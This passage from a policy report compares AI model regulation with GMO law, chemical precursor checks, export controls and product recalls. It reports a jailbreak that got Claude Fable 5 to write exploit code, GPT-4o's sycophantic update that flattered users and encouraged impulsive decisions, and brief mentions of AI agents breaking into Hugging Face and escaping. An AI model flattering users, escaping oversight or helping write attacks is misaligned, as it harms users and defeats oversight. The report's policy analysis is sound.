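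The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop attacks, so an open-weight model that could help with this was available before GLM-5.3 came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites a joint test by the US and UK institutes in July, in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in any of 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

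That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2% and later produced working attacks on Firefox in controlled experiments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but neither fact shows that his warning is wrong.

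Much of the disagreement is about which model to compare GLM-5.3 with. The fairer comparison is with the best model that criminals could already use freely. GLM-5.3 scored 22 percentage points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 and 30 points higher than its own predecessor. It seems to add no new ability to turn flaws into attacks when compared with Mythos 5, but criminals could not simply sign up for Mythos 5, and the public version of that model had safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed models, which could be a mistake when attackers cannot use those closed models.

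Small increases also add up over successive releases, which is why OpenAI's researchers recommended considering absolute risk as well. Suppose that each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than the best model already available did. After n releases, the risk relative to the starting point is

1.1ⁿ

After eight releases it is about 2.1 times as high. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to periodically review whether they should change their threshold because of the trend.

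The GMO rules suggest two ways to track the cumulative effects of successive releases. Risk assessments for a release must consider long-term effects that could accumulate through interaction with other GMOs. The new law also compares gene-edited plants with what conventional breeding could produce, a standard that does not rise with each new plant released. AI developers could likewise compare each model with the open-weight models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest ones. The plant law excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides from its easier regulatory route, whatever the comparison shows. A developer could similarly exclude models with any of a few dangerous abilities from an easier release process.

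### Organisms breed and models do not

An escaped plant needs no human help to multiply. If each plant leaves an average of R successors a year, a population that starts with N₀ plants will have, after t years,

Nₜ = N₀ × Rᵗ

If a population of escaped plants is multiplied by a factor R each year, a thousand plants fall to about 12 in 20 years when R is 0.8 and grow to about 38,000 when R is 1.2. Regulators therefore study the place where an organism will live, because a modest difference in survival there can determine whether the population dies out.

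A model does not reproduce on its own, as an organism does. It spreads when people find it useful enough to copy, and it falls out of use when they prefer something better. This makes it more like StarLink maize, which needed farmers to plant it, than like bentgrass, which spread without them. But an old model file still works, and a single remaining copy can be distributed worldwide within days. StarLink disappeared partly because hardly anyone wanted it, whereas criminals would have good reason to keep a model skilled at hacking.

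People can also improve a model much faster than a weed evolves. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June and less than nine weeks later announced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Both versions use the same base model, so every gain came from further training. Few groups have Z.ai's skills and computers, but any that did could have started from the public weights. An assessment of GLM-5.2 that considered only the removal of its refusals would have missed the possibility that others could make it more capable.

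The dependence on people does give regulators one advantage that they lack with seeds carried along an irrigation ditch. Most people download models from a few large platforms, so removing a dangerous version there would make it harder to find, even if private copies remained. But the platforms would first have to recognise it. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models for what they could do after tampering takes a great deal of computing.

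## Customer checks and export controls for chemicals, dual-use goods and AI models

Under the GMO rules, an authority decides whether a company may release a product. Other dangerous products are too useful to ban, so the law lets companies sell them but requires the seller to find out who is buying and why. For example, hairdressers use hydrogen peroxide and farmers use ammonium nitrate, but both chemicals can also be used to make bombs.

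### Explosives precursors

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use hydrogen peroxide at concentrations above 12%, or nitric acid (used in some metal cleaners) above 3%, unless their country issues licences for it.

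A licence can cover hydrogen peroxide up to 35% and nitric acid up to 10%. Private buyers cannot get a licence for higher concentrations, where, according to the regulation's preamble, the risk outweighs the negligible legitimate use. The authority considers why the applicant needs the stronger product, whether a weaker one would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years.

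Professional buyers do not need this licence, but the supplier has to check them by asking for proof of identity, the company's name, address and tax number, its line of business and what it wants the chemical for. The supplier has to keep these records for 18 months, but need not repeat the check for a year if the customer's orders stay much the same. Farmers count as professionals, so they can still buy strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which private individuals cannot get a licence to buy.

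A purchase is suspicious if, for example, the buyer cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The supplier may refuse a suspicious purchase and must report it within 24 hours, even if the buyer abandons it. According to the European Parliament's summary, online marketplaces have the same reporting duty, and each country must have a contact point open day and night. Central reporting is useful because a buyer turned away by one shop may try another.

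### Dual-use goods and what the exporter knows

Export controls apply to hazardous items that cross a border, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The main laws are Regulation (EU) 2021/821 in Europe and the Export Administration Regulations in the US. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces the American rules.

Each law has a control list that describes goods in technical detail. For example, chemical plants use specially sealed pumps to move corrosive liquids, and a nerve-agent factory would need them too. The lists include these pumps if they are made of certain resistant materials and can move more than 0.6 cubic metres an hour. An EU exporter needs a licence to send one outside the Union, while the American requirement depends on the destination. The exporter often has to submit an end-user statement,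 in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. Buyers can lie in the statement, but officials can check what they declare.

No list can cover every pump that could help make chemical weapons, so both EU and US law add catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. An EU exporter that is aware that its pump is meant for chemical weapons must tell the authority, which decides whether the export needs a licence. US law requires a licence if the exporter knows about such a use, and knowing includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A company therefore cannot protect itself by ignoring a customer's refusal to say what the pump is for. BIS can also tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence.

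A similar catch-all duty for AI would fall mainly on developers that host their models, because they may learn much more about a customer's plans than a pump manufacturer would. Developers that publish their weights would seldom know enough for the duty to apply.

### Grading by legitimate use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, partly by how much legitimate use they have. The same idea could apply to a model's abilities, as in the last column of this table.

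| Schedule | Legitimate use | Example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none outside research, medicine and protection | Sarin, a nerve agent | Writing destructive malware |
| 2 | Some, usually on a modest scale | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and also to make mustard gas | Turning a software flaw into a working attack |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Finding flaws in software |

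The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. A factory can make thousands of tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, but above certain amounts it has to declare its production and accept inspections. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but the convention still covers it because it treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

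Grading a model's abilities by risk would let a developer keep ordinary programming open to everyone and check only the few people who need working attacks. However, a chemical company can sell phosgene without selling sarin, while a model's abilities all come in one file, so only someone hosting the model can use filters to give different customers different abilities.

### Checks on AI users

AI companies already use versions of most of these measures, largely by choice.

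| Rule for precursors | AI equivalent | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker product for the public | Public model with stronger safeguards | Yes, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos |
| Proof of identity and profession | Identity checks and vetted access to risky abilities | For some accounts and abilities |
| Refusing a sale | Refusing a request or closing an account | Routine |
| Report within 24 hours | Telling the police or another authority | Sometimes, mostly at the company's discretion |

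In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its models through its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which its models refuse fewer requests from verified security professionals. Most users of ordinary chatbots give little more than an email address or telephone number. That seems reasonable for harmless requests, since collecting everyone's passport would exclude some people and create an attractive target for thieves.

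Fable and Mythos resemble two concentrations of one chemical, but a jailbreak could give a Fable user some of the capabilities Anthropic reserves for approved Mythos users. The US government had this concern when it restricted both models in June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic considered the jailbreak a narrow problem.

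An identity check also does not reveal a customer's intentions. It would have made the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint harder to open, but a front company with real documents could pass. Vetted access works better when the AI company can verify the stated purpose. For instance, a security tester can prove that they control the website they want to attack, but a student who says a question about toxins is for an essay has little way to prove it.

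Reporting is the least developed of these measures. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a person in British Columbia over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious harm. The same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The precursor rules, by contrast, require a report on suspicion alone.

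A chatbot company could not simply adopt that lower threshold. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 90 reports on attackers and about 100,000 on harmless people, so only about one report in 1,100 would concern an attacker. Human reviewers could remove many of the errors, but they would have to read many private conversations by people who make dark jokes, novelists and worried parents.

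### One transfer is enough

A bomb-maker uses up hydrogen peroxide and has to buy more, so the law gets another chance to notice. If each purchase had an independent 20% chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least one report in ten purchases would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Someone needs to obtain a model's weights only once, so the same check would catch them 20% of the time. Hosted access is more like buying chemicals, because a harmful project usually takes many requests and the developer can cut off the customer before it is finished.

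Model weights also become less secure as more organisations are approved to hold them. If 200 organisations had copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 87%.

A government can stop the remaining shipments of a chemical by revoking the export licence, but nobody can take back model weights once they have been downloaded, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models*. The decision to license weights therefore has to be right before the first download.

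### Published information and the AI Diffusion Rule

US export law generally does not apply to software or technical information that its owner has published for anyone to obtain and pass on. Without this exclusion, a scientist might need a licence to publish an article that foreigners could read. The exclusion also means that an AI developer may need permission to send a file to one foreign company but not to post the same file for everybody.

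The exclusion has exceptions. Since 2020, the rules have covered certain files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online. The government could try to write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, but someone would probably challenge it in court.

BIS left the exclusion in place when it first wrote controls on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it announced on 13 January 2025, would have required a licence to send certain closed weights anywhere in the world, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Closed weights are those the developer has not published. The requirement covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A common estimate for a model that uses all its weights on every token is

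operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for the rule to cover it. Training compute, like tonnage at a chemical site, is fairly easy to measure in advance but is an imperfect guide to danger. A smaller model trained specifically for hacking could be more dangerous than a larger one that mostly writes marketing copy.

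According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule excluded open-weight models as well as smaller closed ones. In a passage Gomes quotes, BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks. A developer could thus have avoided the licence by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would give away such an expensive product for that reason, but the exclusion left publication, the least reversible kind of transfer, uncontrolled.

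The government never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it, BIS moved to rescind it and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. *Curbing Code*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a July 2024 report in which another Commerce Department agency had already recommended leaving available open-weight models unrestricted while preserving the power to act later.

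### Hosted access as an export

On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Anthropic did not send its customers the weights, so the department had to treat use of the models on Anthropic's servers as an export. It is uncertain whether the law allows that.

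The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. American law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as a "deemed export" to their home country. A factory can comply by keeping a few engineers away from certain drawings, but an AI company would have to know the nationality of everyone using the model, including people who reach it through another company's software. For example, an American firm's sales software might send requests to Claude automatically, and one employee in Canada could make the software's use of Claude an export.

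Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that dual-use controls have historically not covered remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. This objection seems strong if the exported item is supposed to be the model, since the weights stay on the developer's servers and the customer receives only the model's answers.

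A model's answer can still be an export. An article in Just Security argues that a detailed missile guidance design is as dangerous in a chatbot's reply as in a leaked document, and that the legal definition of technology covers both. The Law Reform Institute, working with an arms export expert, found that publicly available models could generate information that would probably fall under military export controls. On this view, the developer needs to control particular answers, not the whole service.

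Distillation gives the government a somewhat better argument for controlling access as a whole, because distillation can work even if no single answer would need a licence. But this argument would justify limits on very heavy use, or on companies that train competing models, much more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

Strict controls can also obstruct safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, if a foreign biologist in the United States tests whether a model gives dangerous answers, getting one might itself be a deemed export.

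The department lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, but the legal question remained. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. An article in Lawfare reports that foreign users lost trust and that Sakana, a Japanese competitor, advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Controls on hosted access may therefore push some customers towards models that nobody can monitor.

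### Weights and free speech

Requiring a licence to publish model weights would also raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. Courts there are especially suspicious of any law that makes people ask permission before they publish.

The best precedent is encryption, which the US government placed under export controls as a military technology in the early 1990s. Opponents of the controls printed the source code of an encryption program as a book, because books were exempt, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to post his own encryption code without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final judgment.

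Gomes goes too far in concluding that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and that restrictions on publishing it face the strictest review. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

Model weights may have less free-speech protection than source code. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights that way, although researchers do study them with software. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. These might include the kind the Supreme Court required in a 1965 film censorship case, where the censor had to decide quickly and then either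 allow the film or go to a judge. A licensing office for weights could work under similar deadlines, but it would have to test a model much faster than an EU authority assesses a new crop.

The encryption controls also suggest that export controls on AI models may be hard to enforce. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. However, capable programmers anywhere could write encryption software, while very few companies can train a leading model. This makes controlling model weights more practical than controlling encryption was, as long as the developer keeps the weights secret.

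### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Public comments closed on 15 November.

The proposals separate banned technologies from restricted ones, which need a licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives AI-driven generation of malicious code as an example of a proposed ban, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as an example of a restriction. This distinction is quite similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's grading of chemicals by legitimate use. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are out of date, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

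The draft includes measurable criteria, such as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models, according to 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. It would also ban exports of models trained on data the state classes as core and restrict exports of those trained on important data, regardless of model size.

The Chinese ministry does not count a foreign customer's use of a restricted model through a website, an app or an API as an export. Washington took the opposite position on hosted access in June. Under the ministry's position, installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would be an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get a licence automatically.

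New open-source releases would also receive automatic licences, and the controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, so the draft probably doesn't apply to GLM-5.3. Developers have a reason to publish restricted models early, since publication removes them from the controls.

| Type of transfer | US Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | US directive of June 2026 (lifted) | Chinese draft |
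|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Licence for the two named models | Licence if restricted, sometimes automatic |
| Hosted access for foreigners | Not covered | Licence for the two named models | Not an export |
| Publishing weights | Not covered | Not addressed | Automatic licence |

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the proposed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. This information is useful for an ordinary sale, but an open release has no particular recipient. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. If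 the report is accurate, the process gives officials a record of releases but little time to examine a dangerous one.

### Chokepoints after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places in a supply chain that many users must pass through. The main candidates are the platforms that distribute models, the cloud companies that run them, and the advanced chips the models run on.

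The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a strong case for applying controls to platforms and cloud companies. It argues that users need a site such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company, and that an American ban could reach both. A ban would certainly discourage ordinary businesses, but it would do less to stop someone who already had a copy of the model. The article acknowledges that companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction are the harder problem.

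Governments can count and inspect chips because they are physical goods. On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the requirement as an end-use control. BIS can therefore limit remote access by requiring a licence for the chips, without having to argue that remote use is an export.

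This could slow the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips running for months. Running an existing model takes far less hardware. Two Nvidia H200 processors have enough memory for the most compressed version of GLM-5.3, and renting them at $3 per processor-hour would cost $6 an hour. At that price, the $1,000 of computing used in the Firefox attack would buy roughly 330 processor-hours. A regulator would probably struggle to distinguish such a small job from ordinary business use.

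Khawam's argument is therefore stronger for large-scale use and for future models than for a small group with a copy of an existing one. Chokepoints can still make misuse more expensive, and a company offering a banned model to millions of people would need data centres that officials could find. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the products and services around them. Governments could restrict those sales, but a criminal group could use the weights without buying the products or services.

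Export law also works best in the country the item is leaving. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American licence requirement would therefore not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. China could have stopped it, but its draft rules would automatically license most such releases.

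## Post-market surveillance, withdrawal and recall

Export licences and customer checks apply before a product is handed over, but some faults only appear afterwards. Suppose a new heart valve has a fault that affects one patient in 10,000. A trial with 300 patients has only about a 3% chance of including an affected patient. Regulators of medical devices and cars therefore make producers keep looking for faults after sale and repair or take back products that prove dangerous.

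### The surveillance cycle for medical devices

The European Union's main law on medical devices, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, requires manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance, which means continuing to collect and act on evidence about a device after it is sold. The manufacturer must first write a plan that lists its sources of evidence, such as complaints, hospital reports and published research, and states what results would make it reconsider whether the device is safe enough. The plan must also explain how the manufacturer will trace devices and contact the people who use them.

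When a manufacturer learns of a serious incident that its device may have caused, it must tell the authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether its device was responsible must report anyway, and it can send an incomplete report to meet the deadline.

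The manufacturer does not have to report minor faults and known side effects individually, but it must report a statistically significant increase in them if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. For example, suppose users of an infusion pump normally report about 20 false alarms a month. If the alarms are independent, random variation alone would put most monthly totals between 11 and 29, so a total of 35 deserves an investigation.

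If the investigation confirms a problem, the manufacturer takes corrective action, such as changing the instructions, updating the software, or repairing or replacing the device. The manufacturer tells the authorities beforehand unless the matter is too urgent, and sends users a safety notice that identifies the affected devices and explains the risk and what to do about it.

The regulation distinguishes withdrawal from recall. If 500 faulty pumps are in warehouses and 2,000 are in hospitals, withdrawal keeps the 500 from reaching users, while recall aims to get the 2,000 back. Withdrawal is much easier because the manufacturer and its dealers still have the goods. Recall depends on finding the users and persuading them to act, and recalling an implant may mean another operation, which can be riskier than leaving the device in place.

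### How many recalled cars owners bring in

Cars should be among the easiest products to recall, because each has a unique identification number and American states keep registers of owners. A manufacturer that recalls a car in the United States must mail the owner a letter within 60 days of notifying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair the car for free. It must then report its progress every quarter for two years and every year for another three.

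Even so, more than a third of recalled cars go unrepaired for over a year. In NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the average completion rate for recalls by major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022 is 62.1%, measured after five quarters. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives 65.8% for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022. Both figures leave out some of the cars that are hardest to repair, because the regulator calculates

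completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

NHTSA (2026) lists 1,716 vehicles in a Toyota recall for a driver's air bag that might not inflate. By the sixth quarterly report, dealers had dealt with 1,389 of them, or 81%. Another 135 were unreachable, and excluding them raises the rate to 88%. The first two reports accounted for 1,104 repairs and the last two for only 84, so waiting longer would probably not bring in many of the rest.

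Repair rates in car recalls depend heavily on the car's age. NHTSA found that owners had about 84% of the cars repaired when the oldest car in a recall was no more than three years old. For older cars, its table gives 34% at four to nine years and 63% at ten years or more, but these two labels are probably swapped, because its figures by model year show the opposite pattern. Older cars are less likely to return to the dealer for servicing and more likely to have changed owners. According to NHTSA, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls have a change of owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

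Owners are also less likely to get a recalled vehicle repaired when the remedy is delayed. About 80% of vehicles get repaired when the manufacturer has a remedy ready within 60 days, and roughly 50% when owners have to wait a year. This is only a correlation, since faults that take a year to fix may differ in other ways, but owners who phone a garage and learn it has no parts may well not phone again.

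### The Takata air bags

The largest vehicle recall in American history concerned air bags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier. Their inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can deteriorate after years of heat and humidity. The inflator may then explode when the air bag opens and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. According to NHTSA, the recall covers about 67 million air bags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

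By January 2020, garages had replaced 36 million of the air bags, and about 15.9 million remained (Axios, 2020). Manufacturers eventually repaired or otherwise accounted for some 50 million, according to NHTSA. But twelve years after the first recall, more than 4.8 million vehicles still had the old inflators, according to CARFAX data in Dealership Guy, a car industry newsletter. The inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400.

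Getting even this far took unusual effort. Manufacturers sent people to knock on doors, and one pilot project found that nearly half of the owner records were wrong. Some dealers offered free towing or came to the customer's home, which doubled repairs in some cases. The regulator cannot compel owners to accept a repair. Dealers may not sell a new car with an outstanding recall, but federal law lets them sell a used one. On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for victims, asked states and territories to require the repair when owners renew a registration, have the car inspected or sell it, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

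The surveillance, at least, is still working. Potter, in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*, reports that in November 2026 the two companies recalled about 1.12 million more US vehicles because long-term monitoring suggested that their inflators could rupture. Tests of new air bags could not have revealed this fault, because it takes years to develop.

### The GPT-4o rollback

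Carmakers can now fix some faults by sending new software over the internet, without asking the owner to visit a garage. The developer of a hosted model has an even easier job because users have nothing to return.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it supplied through ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's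 chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post that free users got the old model back first, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

This was close to a complete recall in about a day. The quick change to the instructions reduced the harm while the company prepared the full remedy, and neither step required users to do anything. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault affected a great many conversations within a few days. Restoring the old model did not undo decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

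Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its early explanation was that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

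People often like being flattered, so a developer that watched only approval ratings, whether in testing or after release, might have mistaken sycophancy for an improvement. A device manufacturer has a similar problem if it relies on patient satisfaction to detect a fault that patients cannot feel. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat such problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

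Casper and colleagues contrast this episode with OpenAI's publication of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not reverse.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second case is the US export directive of June 2026, which required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It arrived three days after Anthropic released the models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
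|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the directive, and the same day disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that the jailbreak behind the order came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

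Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

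Anthropic also tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, suspending Fable did very little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no technical case against it. In a car recall, by contrast, the manufacturer has to file a report identifying the product, the safety problem and the planned remedy, so outsiders have something to check.

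Whether or not hosted access legally counts as an export, Anthropic disabled both models within hours of receiving the order, which showed how quickly a developer can stop a hosted model. Withdrawal and recall are practically the same for a hosted model, because closing the service cuts off new and existing users together.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, however, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off American users too. Honda's latest Takata recall is much more precise, covering only cars from certain model years that were sold or ever registered in particular hot and humid areas. Honda can do this because records of those facts already existed. Anthropic could withdraw its product much more easily than Honda, but it lacked the records to do so selectively. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they now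 need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order easier to follow, but they would require collecting sensitive information from a huge number of people who pose no danger.

Users lost both models for two to three weeks, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. The permanent effects are harder to measure. Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. But the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. After the relaunch, some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

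Anthropic could stop the whole service in an evening, but developing and checking a fix for one behaviour took about two weeks. OpenAI had an intermediate option in 2025 because it could change GPT-4o's instructions and restore a recent version that it knew worked. A government that wants to limit the disruption from a suspension could ask the developer to prepare such a fallback in advance.

### What a developer can see after deployment

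OpenAI noticed its problem by monitoring early use and reading feedback, while researchers at another company uncovered the Fable jailbreak. Even when a model is hosted, the developer's own monitoring covers only part of what happens.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government staff and about 200 outside experts. It describes six kinds of monitoring, in which developers can check whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on society.

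The records on a developer's servers are most useful for the first two and for detecting some attacks, but much less useful for harm that occurs later and elsewhere. For example, if a clinic uses an appointment service built on a hosted model, the developer sees requests from the service but may not know that patients wrote them. The service's owner knows which clinic it serves but cannot inspect the model. Only the clinic finds out that a patient received bad advice and missed an urgent appointment, and the developer cannot investigate unless somebody reports it.

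Rao and colleagues describe the sharing of such information as immature. A developer can often learn how people use its model only if downstream actors (the people and companies that host, adapt or use it) monitor that use and report back. These actors may have legal reasons not to, because activity records can contain personal data or be covered by confidentiality promises to customers. Staff also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer does not know about.

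More detailed monitoring can improve safety but reduce privacy. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with its customers. A developer could publish only totals and patterns instead of individual conversations, which protects people better but makes a rare problem harder to trace.

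The study also shows why the trend analysis used for infusion pumps would be difficult to apply to AI. A pump manufacturer has a fairly clear definition of a false alarm and knows roughly how many pumps it has sold. The term "incident" has no settled meaning for AI, and each incident database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If the number of reported incidents doubled in a year, the models might have become more dangerous, more people might be using them, or journalists might have become more interested.

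Some participants were unsure what to do once monitoring had detected something odd. A device manufacturer has to plan its response beforehand. OpenAI's handling of the warnings about its escaping agents in 2026 suggests that AI developers need to do the same.

Once people run a published model on their own machines, the developer loses even these partial records. The developer can count downloads, look for altered versions on public platforms and read what users post, but none of this shows what a private copy is doing. Download counts also miss later copying, since a company may download a file once and put it on 50 servers. Casper and colleagues treat tracing the spread and use of open models as an unsolved technical problem.

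### Recalling a published model

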